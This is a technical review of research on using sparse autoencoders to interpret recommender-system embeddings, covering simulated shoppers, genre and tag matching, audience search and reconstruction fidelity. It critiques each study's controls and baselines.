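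This is encouraging for recommenders, because Alfasi et al. and Kozaczuk et al. both use L1 penalties. They also use small dictionaries, and Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between smaller dictionaries.

Gerasimov and colleagues then repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, but language-model descriptions of the features could still score highly. Measuring stability therefore revealed a failure that the interpretability scores did not, though a stable feature can still be meaningless.

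Unstable features can still reflect real structure. In a simulation with 32 dimensions, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 of 100 features in a single plane. SAEs repeatedly found the plane but divided it differently each time, so a given feature from it reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. If several similar tastes in a recommender share a small region of the embedding space, an analyst might be able to trust the region but not any one feature in it.

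### Seventy-five known shopping modes

Kozaczuk and colleagues respond to these criticisms by testing user embeddings. They had a language model generate 75 behavioural modes, from "audiophile" to "new parent", and simulated 100,000 shoppers, each with two to six modes in known proportions. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a purchase history for each shopper. The histories had a median of 55 orders, and 5 to 20 per cent of the orders in each belonged to none of the shopper's modes.

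User embeddings were made by running each product name through a text model, averaging the results over the shopper's purchases, and projecting the average onto between 16 and 128 random directions. The 75 modes have to overlap heavily in 16 dimensions, while in 128 each could in principle have its own direction.

The comparison included an SAE with 300 features and several older methods. PCA finds the directions of greatest variation, keeping them at right angles to each other. FastICA, a form of independent component analysis, looks for directions along which users' values are as independent as possible. K-Means divides the users into clusters and describes each user by their similarity to the cluster centres. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) builds each embedding by adding parts, never subtracting them. All the methods except NMF used about as many active features per user as there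 were true modes, a number nobody knows for real shoppers.

The main measure counts a mode as recovered if one of the method's directions has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the mode's true direction. A second measure compares each user's code with the user's true mixture of modes. It sums all the features that correspond to the same mode, so it does not penalise an SAE for splitting "dog lover" into four features.

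| Dimensions | Recovery of the modes' directions | Match to users' true mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | SAE and K-Means tied at about 80% | K-Means level with the SAE or slightly ahead |
| 24 | K-Means ahead under a stricter threshold of 0.8 | K-Means level with the SAE or slightly ahead |
| 32 | SAE ahead of all the older methods | SAE ahead |
| 48 | SAE ahead | FastICA ahead |
| 128 | SAE ahead | FastICA ahead |

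The stricter threshold of 0.8 separates the methods more clearly. The SAE's recovery rises from 47 per cent of modes at 16 dimensions to 98 per cent at 128, while K-Means stays between 69 and 74 per cent at every size. PCA never recovers more than 9 per cent, even at the looser threshold of 0.7, because its directions have to be at right angles to each other and the modes are not. NMF does worse than the SAE at every size.

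The SAE therefore usually found the right directions, under conditions where PCA failed. However, its individual features matched the modes only loosely, with a typical correlation of about 0.35 at 128 dimensions. Merging features with similar directions raised this to about 0.70, which confirms that the SAE had been splitting single modes across several features.

Kozaczuk and colleagues also took the single best feature for each mode and measured what share of its top-ranked users had that mode. In a test at 128 dimensions, FastICA's features were the most monosemantic, with an average share of 0.75, compared with 0.53 for a merged SAE, 0.39 for K-Means and 0.28 for the raw dimensions. The researchers point out that the simulation suits FastICA because it draws the modes almost independently.

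All of these figures are much higher than the 7 to 9 per cent that three SAEs recovered in the language-model simulation, but the shopper simulation was easier. It had at most five modes per dimension, compared with 32 in the other simulation. Its average mode had more than 5,000 users, whereas the rarest features in the language-model simulation hardly ever appeared. A catalogue with thousands of tiny niches would be closer to the language-model simulation.

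### A random baseline in a small space

Kozaczuk and colleagues also ran the soft-frozen decoder on the simulated shoppers. It performed about as well as the trained SAE only at low dimensions and fell behind as the number of dimensions grew. They conclude that the near-equivalence of the two in language models does not hold for user embeddings with moderately sized dictionaries.

Geometry supports this conclusion, but it also suggests that the soft-frozen decoder is a strange baseline for recommenders. Its directions can turn by up to 37 degrees, and a direction counts as recovering a mode if it ends up within about 46 degrees of it. A direction can therefore recover a mode if it starts within about 82 degrees of it, which is nearly a right angle. In 16 dimensions, about 90 of 300 random directions start that close to any given mode, compared with about 20 in 128 dimensions. In the 2,304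 dimensions of Gemma's vectors, practically none of the 73,728 directions would.

In a small embedding space, the "nearly random" SAE has plenty of freedom to learn the right answer, so its tie with the trained SAE at 16 dimensions doesn't mean that the trained SAE learned nothing. At 128 dimensions, it can still reach about 20 candidates per mode, so beating it means less than beating a truly random dictionary.

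A completely frozen decoder is a fairer test, but its results need to be compared with chance recovery. At 16 dimensions, 300 fixed random directions would recover about 23 per cent of the modes by chance at the 0.7 threshold, well below the SAE's 80 per cent. At 24 dimensions, chance recovery falls below 2 per cent.

### Whether the simulation assumes its answer

An average of purchases from a few modes is approximately a sparse sum of mode directions, so the averaging itself gives the embeddings the structure that an SAE is designed to find. The experiment therefore tests whether an SAE can find those directions despite noise and overlap, not whether a recommender's embeddings have such directions.

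The text model also helps because it places a dog lead near dog food based on what the words mean, before anyone has bought either. A collaborative filter has to learn the connection from shoppers who buy both.

Kozaczuk and colleagues partly meet this objection with a second experiment. They trained SASRec, a transformer that predicts the next item in a user's history, on the simulated purchases. It received only product IDs, so it could learn about the products only from the histories. They averaged its final vectors over each shopper's history to get a 256-dimensional embedding for each shopper.

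| Method | Match to users' true mixtures | Typical correlation of one feature with its mode | Modes recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible linear readout | 0.78 | – | – |
| SAE | 0.58 | 0.28 | 97% |
| SAE with similar features merged | 0.54 | 0.54 | 95% |
| FastICA | 0.53 | 0.62 | 59% |
| K-Means | 0.45 | 0.30 | 52% |
| PCA | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0% |

The first row comes from a linear formula fitted using the true mixtures, so it indicates how much information about those mixtures the embeddings contain. The trained recommender kept most of that information, and the SAE recovered 73 of the 75 modes. On averaged text embeddings of the same size, FastICA had recovered 95 per cent and K-Means 79 per cent, so their recovery fell far more than the SAE's when the embeddings came from a trained model.

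In a harder variant, the recommender had only 64 dimensions, fewer than the number of modes, so it had to store the modes along overlapping directions. The SAE recovered 71 per cent of them, while FastICA recovered none. This is the best evidence from the simulations that a recommender trained only on behaviour can hold readable concepts in superposition and that an SAE can find most of them.

The shoppers are still artificial. Each purchase is an independent draw from one of the shopper's modes or from noise, as the theory assumes, whereas a real person might buy a phone case because they have just bought a phone. The simulated market is also unusually predictable. The most popular 1 per cent of products account for 51 per cent of purchases, compared with 19 per cent in the real Amazon purchase histories that Kozaczuk and colleagues study, and SASRec placed the correct next product in its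 top ten 93 per cent of the time.

The simulated shoppers average 58 purchases each, while the fashion data of Alfasi and colleagues has about eight ratings per user, which gives much less evidence about each user's tastes. The fashion embeddings also describe products and come from matrix factorization, a combination that neither experiment covers.

### Controls run and missing

The table lists which controls the two studies report.

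| Control | Kozaczuk and colleagues, simulated shoppers | Kozaczuk and colleagues, real data | Alfasi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random feature directions | Yes | No | No |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Yes | No | No |
| Several SAE seeds | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same recommender retrained with a new seed | No | No | No |
| Embeddings from a randomised recommender | No | No | No |
| Purchases shuffled between users | No | No | No |

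Kozaczuk and colleagues did not test the soft-frozen decoder on real data because the dictionaries there have only four features per dimension, a range in which it had underperformed in simulation. This inference is reasonable, but it assumes the point in doubt, that real embeddings behave like simulated ones.

Their seed tests are also narrower than they may appear from the table. On the simulated SASRec embeddings, repeated SAE trainings recovered between 97 and 100 per cent of the modes, so SAEs trained with different seeds must have learned mostly the same ones. On real data, they used five seeds for the shopping embeddings and two for the film embeddings, but tested how well the features could be used to find audiences described in words, which two SAEs could do equally well with different features. They also shuffled the order of purchases within each simulated history before training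 SASRec, but this kept each shopper linked to the same products.

Alfasi and colleagues' comparison with a standard SAE can't replace these controls. If the embeddings or the scoring method would make any SAE look meaningful, both SAEs would benefit equally.

### What a matrix factorization study would need

Alfasi and colleagues' monosemanticity scores show why a baseline matters. Each score is an average of the cosine similarities between products, weighted by activation. Their 50 features score between 0.075 and 0.201, mostly in two clusters, at 0.08 to 0.11 and at 0.16 to 0.19, which the researchers interpret as broad and specialised features.

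We can calculate the score for embeddings that contain no information by assuming that products are scattered evenly in every direction in 20 dimensions, and that a feature's activation is the cosine c between a product and the feature's direction, or zero if c is negative. With many products, the weighted average of the pairwise similarities equals the squared length of the weighted average product vector. That vector points along the feature's direction, and its length is the average of max(c, 0) × c divided by the average of max(c, 0). In 20 dimensions, the length is 0.025 / 0.0903 ≈ 0.277, so the score is about 0.077.

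The lowest scores in the fashion data are 0.076, 0.077 and 0.079. The feature in this calculation is active for half of all products. If a negative bias restricts it to one product in six, the score for pure noise rises to about 0.17, and to about 0.21 at one in ten. Even if the embeddings had no structure, features that differed only in how often they were active could therefore produce the whole reported range, including both clusters.

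The fashion features may still be meaningful, because real embeddings are not scattered evenly and some of the features have specific labels that would be unlikely to fit random groups of products. But the scores are not evidence of meaning until someone also calculates them for a suitable baseline.

The most informative baseline would shuffle the purchases. A researcher picks two purchases at random, such as one shopper's dress and another's running shoes, and swaps the products, unless one of the shoppers already has the other's product. After millions of swaps, every shopper still has the same number of purchases and every product the same number of buyers, but any connection between a shopper's purchases is gone. The researcher then trains the same matrix factorization on the shuffled data and runs the same SAE, and also has to repeat the search for the settings that maximise the monosemanticity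 score.

Shuffling the purchases is a stricter test than filling the embeddings with random numbers because it preserves popularity. With only about eight purchases per shopper, the model will also fit coincidences and form clusters around them. If a feature looks just as coherent after shuffling, its coherence comes from popularity, coincidence or the SAE. A women's clothing feature that appears only with the real purchases reflects what shoppers have in common.

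Testing the feature names takes less work. The researcher keeps the trained SAE but assigns the product titles and categories to the embeddings at random, then asks the language model to name the features again. Many random groups would probably still get the label "Clothing, Shoes & Jewelry", and if women's clothing is common in the catalogue, a few might get the more specific label "women's clothing". The researcher then subtracts the number of specific labels in this random run from the number in the original result.

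Training several SAEs on the same embeddings with different random seeds would show whether the features depend on the SAE's starting values. Retraining the recommender with different seeds as well would show whether they depend on one particular factorization. After retraining the recommender, the researcher should compare which products activate the features, because the directions can rotate between training runs.

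Finally, the study needs a version with known answers. One could keep each shopper's real number of purchases, use planted tastes to generate which products they buy, train the matrix factorization on those purchases and check whether the SAE finds those tastes. Datta and colleagues did something similar for their metadata method, and its match with the planted preferences fell to 0.22 in the hardest setting. A score that low could mean either that the recommender failed to learn the tastes or that the method failed to find them. The linear readout that Kozaczuk and colleagues use as a ceiling helps to separate these cases. If it can recover the planted tastes from the embeddings and the SAE can't, the recommender learned the tastes and the SAE missed them.

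## Whether recovered features match genres, tags and categories

Another way to test whether an SAE's features reflect anything people recognise is to compare them with item labels. Researchers have used film genres, music styles, viewers' tags, survey answers and product categories. They found many matches, but the number depends heavily on how a match is defined.

### Purity among the strongest items

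Arviv and colleagues trained their matrix factorization model and neural recommender on MovieLens 1M, a set of a million film ratings, and on listening records from Last.fm. After GPT-4.5 had named the features, they calculated each feature's purity, the share of its 10, 20 or 50 most strongly activating items that carry the matching label in the dataset. A purity of 0.52 at 50 means that 26 of the feature's top 50 films belong to the matching genre.

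Purity means little without the genre's base rate, because half of a random selection of films might be dramas. As a rough base rate, the last column of the table gives the genre's share of all viewing records in the larger MovieLens collection that Klenitskiy and colleagues used.

| Genre | Matrix factorization, top 10 | Matrix factorization, top 50 | Neural model, top 10 | Neural model, top 50 | Share of viewings |
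|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horror | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| Comedy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Science fiction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Drama | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Children's | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Action | 0.90 | 0.60 | no match | no match | 0.31 |
| Crime | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Animation | 0.40 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.08 |

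The horror features match their genre closely. In the neural model, 48 of the horror feature's top 50 films are horror films, about 14 times the base rate. The same model's drama feature has a purity of 0.65, only 1.4 times the base rate. The crime feature has a lower purity than drama, 0.52, but that is more than two and a half times the base rate for crime. These ratios are approximate because purity is calculated from films and the base rates from viewings.

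Arviv and colleagues say the neural model's crime feature has low purity because it responds to films that are about crime but lack the genre label. That may be true, but they don't report how many such films there are, and they could say the same of a feature unrelated to crime. A fair check would be to mix the feature's top films with others and have someone who doesn't know which are which pick out the ones about crime.

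Purity at 10 also overstates how well features match their names, because GPT-4.5 named each feature after seeing its strongest items. If seven of a feature's top ten films happen to be comedies, GPT-4.5 will probably name it a comedy feature, and the feature will score 0.7. The figures for the top 50 are more reliable, since a coincidence among ten films is unlikely to continue through the next forty.

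The published results also leave out most of the music features. For Last.fm, Arviv and colleagues list ten styles and popularity, but they found no match for one of the styles in the matrix factorization model. The other ten entries cover at most 10 of the 70 features in that model's SAE. The rest could be readable, meaningless or duplicates. The film results are more complete, covering up to 16 of 22 features, but 7 of the 18 MovieLens genres, including westerns and war films, do not appear. Two of the purity values also can't be exact shares. For example, the purity of 0.38 reported for animation among 20 films would require 7.6 animated films.

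### Beyond the fifty strongest items

Purity depends on a feature's top 50 films, about 1 per cent of the 3,706 in MovieLens 1M. A feature whose top 50 films all belong to one genre can still be inactive for most films in that genre, or weakly active for thousands of films outside it.

Klenitskiy and colleagues trained a transformer called GPTRec on MovieLens-20M, decomposed its hidden vectors into 2,048 features, and ran the model on viewers it had not been trained on. For each of 19 genres, they found the feature whose activation correlated best with whether the film belonged to that genre. They also measured sensitivity, the share of the genre's viewings for which the feature was active at all.

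| Genre | Correlation of the best feature | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Horror | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Science fiction | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Comedy | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Western | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Action | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Drama | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Crime | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Mean of all 19 | 0.44 | 0.57 |

The action feature illustrates the difference between the two approaches. When it is strongly active, the film is usually an action film, so the feature would score well on purity. But it is inactive for 56 per cent of action viewings. The researchers suggest that it captures only one kind of action film.

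Some genres have no feature of their own. Animation and children's films share a single best feature, as do thrillers and mysteries. In BERT4Rec, another transformer trained on the same films, the best correlation for westerns was only 0.16, and increasing that feature made the model recommend more war films instead. Picking the best feature for each genre always produces a match, even when the SAE has found no feature that represents the genre.

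To check intermediate activations, Wang and colleagues divided each feature's activations into ten levels and recorded how often the recommender's top film fitted the feature's description. The share rose fairly smoothly with the activation level. Even at lower levels it stayed above the average over all films and descriptions, which was 0.016 for matrix factorization. Weak activations therefore carry some of the same meaning as strong ones, though less reliably.

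### Present in the numbers, or isolated by the SAE?

As in the simulations, a linear readout can show whether the recommender never learned a genre or the SAE failed to isolate it. Here the readout is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the genre labels to find the direction that best predicts the genre.

Probes on GPTRec's vectors reached a mean correlation of 0.7 with genres, compared with 0.44 for the best SAE features and 0.20 for the best original dimensions. The probe result is unlikely to be due to chance, because each probe fits only 64 weights, one per dimension, to a very large number of viewings. The vectors therefore clearly contain genre information and are not opaque as a whole. The SAE recovered a good part of this information without labels, and single dimensions contained much less of it.

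The comparison with the original dimensions is somewhat unfair, because each genre's best match is chosen from 2,048 SAE features but only 64 recommender dimensions. Suppose a genre's probe direction has a correlation of 0.7 with the genre, and the vectors vary equally in every direction. A direction whose cosine with the probe is c then has a correlation of about 0.7c. The best of 64 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.3 and so a correlation of about 0.2, which is what the original dimensions achieved. The best of 2,048 would have a correlation of about 0.3. The number of candidates could therefore explain some of the SAE's advantage but probably not all of it, although this estimate ignores the thresholds that keep features at zero. Klenitskiy and colleagues also found that enlarging the dictionary beyond 256 features made little difference to the mean correlation.

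The features' advantage over the original dimensions was largest for rare genres such as documentaries, film noir and westerns. For adventure films, the best feature was no better than the best dimension. On Music4All, a dataset of listening histories, the mean correlation was about 0.33 for features and 0.16 for dimensions, and the best feature for Korean pop reached 0.88. Pop in general, which accounts for 45 per cent of the listening records, was an exception. Its best feature had a correlation of 0.23, well below that of one of the original dimensions. The researchers think that pop is too broad for an SAE, whose features respond to subsets of it. Broad concepts can therefore be easier to read in the original dimensions than in the SAE's features.

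Wang and colleagues compared SAE features with recommenders' original dimensions, taking the number of candidates into account. They studied a matrix factorization model, a recommender based on a graph of users and items, and two sequential recommenders, using data on groceries, films, music and local businesses. They applied the same naming and prediction test to each recommender's 64 original dimensions and to its SAE features. The table shows the total number of descriptions that reached the 0.8 threshold.

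| Recommenders | Original dimensions that passed | SAE features that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 16 of 256 (6%) | 449 of 3,719 (12%) |
| All four | 85 of 1,024 (8%) | 2,077 of 15,007 (14%) |

The SAEs produced 24 times as many readable units as the original dimensions, but mostly because they had many more units. The share of units that were readable less than doubled overall. For one sequential model on the film data, a slightly larger share of the original dimensions was readable (7 of 64) than of the SAE features (81 of 804). The totals are approximate because two of the recommenders have identical feature counts for films and music, which looks like a copying error.

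### Features without a matching label

An SAE can recover concepts that have no catalogue label, and comparing its features with those labels will miss them. Klenitskiy and colleagues found a feature that responds to Japanese anime but hardly at all to other animated films. Another responds to the *Star Wars* series, and films with "Star Wars" in the title accounted for 69 per cent of its activation in the 100 cases where it was strongest. In a genre table, these would appear as mediocre features for animation and science fiction.

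Several features track when a film came out. GPTRec's SAE has one for films from the 1980s and another for films from around 2004 and 2005, both regardless of genre. In Arviv and colleagues' matrix factorization, 49 of the top 50 films for one feature were golden-age classics, and another feature was 94 per cent pure for 1990s action films. The recommenders had no release dates, so they must have learned these periods from who watched what.

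Popularity is an even clearer example of a readable feature that describes behaviour. Arviv and colleagues found a popularity feature in both recommenders and on both datasets. The ten films that activated it most strongly ranked, on average, in the top 4 per cent by popularity in matrix factorization and in the top 1 per cent in the neural model. This feature would count as unreadable under a test that accepted only genres.

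Some features respond almost entirely to a single film. One responds to the first episode of *Star Wars* and another to the fourth, and neither responds to the other's film. Klenitskiy and colleagues also looked for features that match the 20 most frequent actors and directors, and the best ones had mean correlations of 0.51 and 0.52, compared with 0.15 and 0.13 for original dimensions. This seems to be one of the best results, but single-film features could explain it even if GPTRec hasn't learned who acts in which films. If a quarter of an actor's viewings are of one blockbuster, a feature that responds only to that blockbuster will have a correlation of about 0.5 with the actor, because the correlation is roughly the square root of the share. Leaving out each actor's most popular film would show whether this explains the result.

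Tags written by viewers cover much more than genres do. Spišák and colleagues took the tags that occur at least 100 times in MovieLens-25M and calculated the entropy of each tag's activation across the 8,192 features of an SAE. The entropy is zero if a single feature has all the activation and rises as more features share it. They did this for three SAEs, one on a recommender called MultVAE and two, trained with different reconstruction losses, on another called ELSA.

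| Tag | MultVAE | ELSA, squared-error loss |
|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 2.1 | – |
| Quentin Tarantino | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| Boring | 5.4 | 7.3 |
| Average over all tags | 6.3 | 8.3 |

The most selective tags mostly name people and franchises, while the least selective are vague ones such as "boring" or describe the disc rather than the film. This pattern is plausible, since "boring" can apply to films of every kind, but the measure also favours tags that apply to few films. Each film activates at most 16 features in these SAEs, so a tag applied to only a handful of films can't be spread across many features, whatever those films have in common. Separating the two effects would require comparing each tag with random groups of the same number of films.

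In the SAE for ELSA with squared-error loss, 834 of the 8,192 features, about a tenth, are the most specific match for at least one tag. This count can include unreadable features, because every tag has a best match, however poor. It can also miss readable ones, because there can't be more best matches than tags, and several tags often share one.

Some features are the best match for several tags. One is the best match for "Ralph Fiennes", "Anthony Hopkins", "Edward Norton", "FBI" and "Hannibal Lecter". Its most distinctive tag is "Hannibal Lecter", which explains the others, since all are connected with films about that character. If that tag had been missing, an analyst might have called this the FBI feature. Another feature is the best match for "space action", "space adventure" and "classic sci-fi". Spišák and colleagues suspect that this is partly due to the first *Star Wars* film, which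 has all three tags and receives more than 0.6 per cent of all the tags in the data. The tags of one very popular film can thus make separate concepts look like one.

### What human raters saw

People can recognise a theme for which no label exists. Three recommendation experts compared 100 of Wang and colleagues' descriptions with the items that activate the features, and gave an average rating of 3.89 out of 4. A rating of 4 meant that all the items share key similarities.

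The researchers drew these 100 descriptions at random from those that scored above 0.8 in the prediction test, so the result applies to about the best seventh of the features. It confirms that descriptions which pass an automatic test also convince people, but it doesn't estimate how many features are readable. The experts also saw each description only with its own feature. Having them rate some mismatched pairs as well would have shown how easily they were satisfied.

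The experts' agreement was only fair, with a kappa of about 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is less worrying than it seems because when nearly every rating is a 4, even raters who answered independently would agree most of the time, so kappa is low even if they rarely differ.

### Finding people by description

Kozaczuk and colleagues tested whether feature names are good enough to use. Given a description of an audience, such as "new parent", a language model picks the relevant features by name, and the system ranks users by how active those features are. The main measure is lift. If a tenth of all users belong to the audience and a fifth of the top-ranked users do, the lift is 2.

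One dataset contains 1.8 million Amazon purchases by 5,027 people in the United States, who also answered a survey. For six interests, including coffee, gardening and board games, the system used purchases made before 2021 to find people who would later buy products in the relevant categories. For two life events, having a child and moving house, the labels came from the survey. These survey labels are the most persuasive in any of the studies, because people reported the events themselves and no catalogue contains them.

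The other dataset is MovieLens 1M, with embeddings from two transformers, SASRec and BERT4Rec. The 32 audiences included Tarantino fans and viewers of classic musicals. A viewer belonged to an audience after watching at least three films from a list.

The researchers compared the SAE with two older methods, FastICA and K-Means, whose features were named the same way. A third method used no decomposition and ranked people by how similar the request's text was to the names of the categories or films in their histories.

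| Task | SAE | FastICA | K-Means | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six shopping interests | 1.93 | 1.86 | 1.85 | 1.39 |
| Two life events | 5.30 | 4.75 | 4.29 | 2.13 |
| Film audiences, SASRec | 2.53 | – | 2.16 | 1.64 |
| Film audiences, BERT4Rec | 2.38 | – | 2.41 | 1.64 |

All the decompositions made the embeddings searchable in plain language, with modest differences between them. The SAE had the highest lift on the shopping data, by a statistically significant margin. Its lift on the film data did not differ significantly from K-Means, but it gave a score to 98 per cent of the people it should have found, compared with 81 to 85 per cent for K-Means. The SAE also described audiences with less repetition. For people who watch the *Jurassic Park* films, its top five features covered five different themes, including science fiction action, while the top five K-Means features were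 all variations on comedy.

Part of the SAE's lead also depends on which language model names the features. When Kozaczuk and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B name the features from one training run instead, the SAE stayed ahead on average, but its lead over FastICA on life events shrank from 0.32 to about 0.03. These results are good evidence that the embeddings contain readable structure, but weaker evidence that finding it requires an SAE.

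The shopping embeddings are an imperfect test of collaborative filtering because the researchers built them from counts of each person's purchases in 1,864 product categories. The categories were therefore part of the input, so finding a feature for dog food buyers is less surprising when dog food was one of the categories. The film embeddings came from viewing histories alone, but viewers count as part of an audience if they have seen three films from its list. Someone who has seen a thousand films will meet that threshold for almost any list, and 4,504 of the 6,040 viewers count as fans of quirky independent films. An additional test with 14 demographic labels avoids this problem because the labels don't come from the titles people watched. On that test, text similarity did barely better than chance, and the SAE did significantly better than text similarity.

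### The Amazon Fashion features

Compared with these studies, Alfasi and colleagues made little use of labels. Their catalogue sorts products into 1,051 categories. They kept the 500 categories with at least 40 products and recorded which products belong to each. They also removed products with fewer than 5 ratings and users with fewer than 3, leaving 182,207 products and about 1.09 million users. But they report no purity, correlation or sensitivity for any category. As evidence that the features are readable, they give a monosemanticity score and names from a language model.

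To save computing time, the matrix factorization was trained on only 40 per cent of the users. That leaves an average of about 20 buyers per product, and only about two for a product that originally had five ratings. No method could read much from the embeddings of products with so few buyers, because they must depend largely on their random starting values and on which user-product pairs without a recorded interaction the training happened to sample.

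If product i has activation aᵢ and the similarity of products i and j is sᵢⱼ, the monosemanticity score is

Σ aᵢaⱼsᵢⱼ / Σ aᵢaⱼ

with both sums running over all pairs. Suppose a feature has activations of 1, 1 and 0.2 for three products, and the first two have a similarity of 0.6 while the third is unrelated to either. The score is 0.6 / (1 + 0.2 + 0.2) ≈ 0.43. The score comes from work on images, where sᵢⱼ is the similarity of two images instead of the cosine between two product embeddings.

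Using the cosine makes the score partly circular. A feature is strongly active for products whose embeddings point in roughly its direction, so those embeddings are similar to each other by definition, even if the direction means nothing. For example, if every product in a group has a cosine of 0.8 with some direction and the products are otherwise unrelated, their average similarity to one another is 0.8² = 0.64. A measure from outside the embedding space, such as how many categories two products share, would avoid this problem.

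Wang and colleagues also compare items within the recommender's own space. In 15 of 16 combinations of recommender and dataset, the two strongest items of a feature were more alike than those of an original dimension. Dimensions are also directions in that space, so comparing features with them is fairer than scoring features alone. But the comparison included only features and dimensions whose descriptions had passed the prediction test, which left at most 11 dimensions in each combination.

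In the fashion data, features 41, 44 and 43 scored highest, and features 3, 1 and 0 scored lowest. The names also tend to become more specific as the feature numbers rise. Features 0 to 21 have most of the broad names, features 22 to 35 lean slightly towards men's or women's products, and features 36 to 49 have the most specific names, including kinds of women's clothing, footwear and accessories. Alfasi and colleagues interpret this pattern as a hierarchy in the embeddings, although the naming prompt may account for part of the pattern.

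They identified six features for women's products, numbered 3, 32, 39, 41, 45 and 48, and checked that the top products of each were women's clothing and accessories. Feature 3 is the fourth of the 50, which contradicts their statement that such features occur only among the later ones, as expected in a hierarchy. It has a clear name even though it belongs to the broad group, and its score of 0.076 is the lowest of all the features they list.

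The researchers' explanation is that the products share a category but are scattered across the embedding space, so the score and the name reflect different aspects of meaning. A simpler possibility is that the two are based on mostly different products. The language model named each feature from its 25 strongest products, but the researchers calculated the scores on a sample of 5,000 of the 182,207 products. If they drew the sample at random, it would contain on average fewer than one of those 25. Feature 3 may well be about women's clothing among its strongest products and about nothing in particular below them, which is also a weakness of purity.

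The lists are also easier to interpret against a base rate. Women's products made up about 53 per cent of the recommendations that the unmodified system gave to 50 sampled users, so a list with a majority of women's products would be unremarkable, while a list of 25 with no men's products would be strong evidence of a match. Alfasi and colleagues describe the lists as consistent but don't give the counts.

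They acknowledge that the score relates only indirectly to what people find meaningful, that the names the language model gives the features may reflect its biases, and that human annotators would be more reliable. They also note that they studied a single dataset whose categories divide strongly by gender, so the features for women's products may be peculiar to fashion. They think that using more than 50 features might reveal finer concepts.

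The table of 500 categories would allow a much better test without retraining the recommender or the SAE. For each category, one could find the feature and the original dimension that correlate best with it, and train a probe on the 20 numbers to check whether the embeddings contain the category at all. The features would then have to correlate with the categories better than the dimensions do, by more than one would expect just from there being more features.

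## How much of the recommender's behaviour the decomposition keeps

A feature can match a genre closely and still account for very little of what a recommender does. An SAE rarely rebuilds an embedding exactly, and its features describe only the rebuilt part. If x is an item's embedding, x̂ the rebuilt version and e = x − x̂ the remainder, the score for a user u splits in two:

u·x = u·x̂ + u·e

In the earlier worked example of an SAE with an L1 penalty, the remainder contributed 0.4 of one user's score of 1.8 and all of another user's score of 0.2. The features cannot explain that part of the scores, however readable they are.

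### Measuring what survives

To find out how much an SAE keeps, researchers replace the embeddings with their reconstructions, leave the rest of the recommender unchanged and recompute the recommendations. Most then measure accuracy on items held back from each user's history. Recall@20 is the share of those items that appear in the top 20. nDCG@20 also gives more weight to items ranked higher. Each held-back item in the top 20 adds 1/log₂(r + 1), where r is its rank, and the total is divided by the highest total possible.

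Suppose a user has two held-out films and the recommender ranks them first and third. The ranking scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 out of a possible 1.63, so nDCG is 0.92. If the rebuilt embeddings move the third-ranked film to seventh, nDCG falls to 0.82, but Recall@20 doesn't change.

Accuracy is only an indirect test of fidelity, because two recommenders can be equally accurate and still recommend different items. Comparing their recommendation lists is more direct. Rank-biased overlap measures how many items two lists share at each depth, giving most weight to the top. Kendall's tau measures how often two lists put pairs of items in the same order.

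### Two recommenders, two outcomes

In the largest test, Spišák and colleagues trained 288 SAEs on user embeddings from film and music data. One of their recommenders, ELSA, adds up the embeddings of the items a user has consumed and scores every other item by its dot product with that sum. The other, MultVAE, is a variational autoencoder that represents each user by a probability distribution and uses a neural network to turn a point from that distribution into scores.

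On the film data, ELSA with 1,024 dimensions had an nDCG@20 of 0.360. Top-K SAEs kept most of this with very few active features:

| Active features | Training loss | nDCG@20 kept | Cosine similarity to the original embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Squared error | 87% | – |
| 32 | Squared error | 94% | 0.90 |
| 32 | Cosine | 97% | 0.91 |

The features preserve the recommender's accuracy better than they preserve the embedding. A rebuilt embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the original, which means it points about 26 degrees away. Even when scaled to fit the original as closely as possible, it misses 19 per cent of the original's squared length, yet nDCG fell by only 6 per cent. Much of what the features miss evidently has little effect on whether held-back films reach the top 20, though it could still affect which other films appear there.

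MultVAE lost far more accuracy, and training with the cosine loss made its results much worse. Spišák and colleagues attribute this to how each recommender uses an embedding. Doubling the length of a user's embedding in ELSA doubles the scores of all the items the user hasn't consumed, so their order stays the same and only the embedding's direction matters. In MultVAE, the distance between the original and the rebuilt embedding matters too, and the cosine loss doesn't keep that distance small.

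This explanation fits the failure of the cosine loss better than the rest of the result. Squared error keeps the distance small, but MultVAE still lost more accuracy than ELSA under that loss, possibly because MultVAE's neural network magnifies some small errors. MultVAE's features were also the most selective for viewers' tags, so features can be easy to name even when they reproduce the recommender's behaviour badly.

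Spišák and colleagues expect other recommenders that rely on angles to behave like ELSA, and they name matrix factorization as a candidate. That is plausible for user embeddings, whose length doesn't affect the order of a user's recommendations, but less plausible for item embeddings, which Alfasi and colleagues decompose. For the user (2, 0), items at (1, 0) and (3, 0) score 2 and 6 even though they point in the same direction, and an SAE that kept only directions would lose that difference.

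### The data matter as well as the model

Spišák and colleagues call Wang and colleagues' conclusions about adding SAEs to any recommender over-optimistic, and present their own MultVAE result as a correction. They describe Wang and colleagues' work as a test of one transformer, SASRec. The current version of that work covers four recommenders, but none is variational, so the objection still applies.

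Wang and colleagues rebuilt 64-dimensional user vectors from eight active features. The percentages below compare nDCG@10 after reconstruction with the original value.

| Recommender | Groceries | Films | Music | Local businesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 96% | 93% | 77% | 94% |
| LightGCN (graph-based) | 95% | 100% | 79% | 94% |
| SASRec (sequential) | 91% | 93% | 76% | 93% |
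| TiMiRec (sequential) | 88% | 97% | 78% | 80% |

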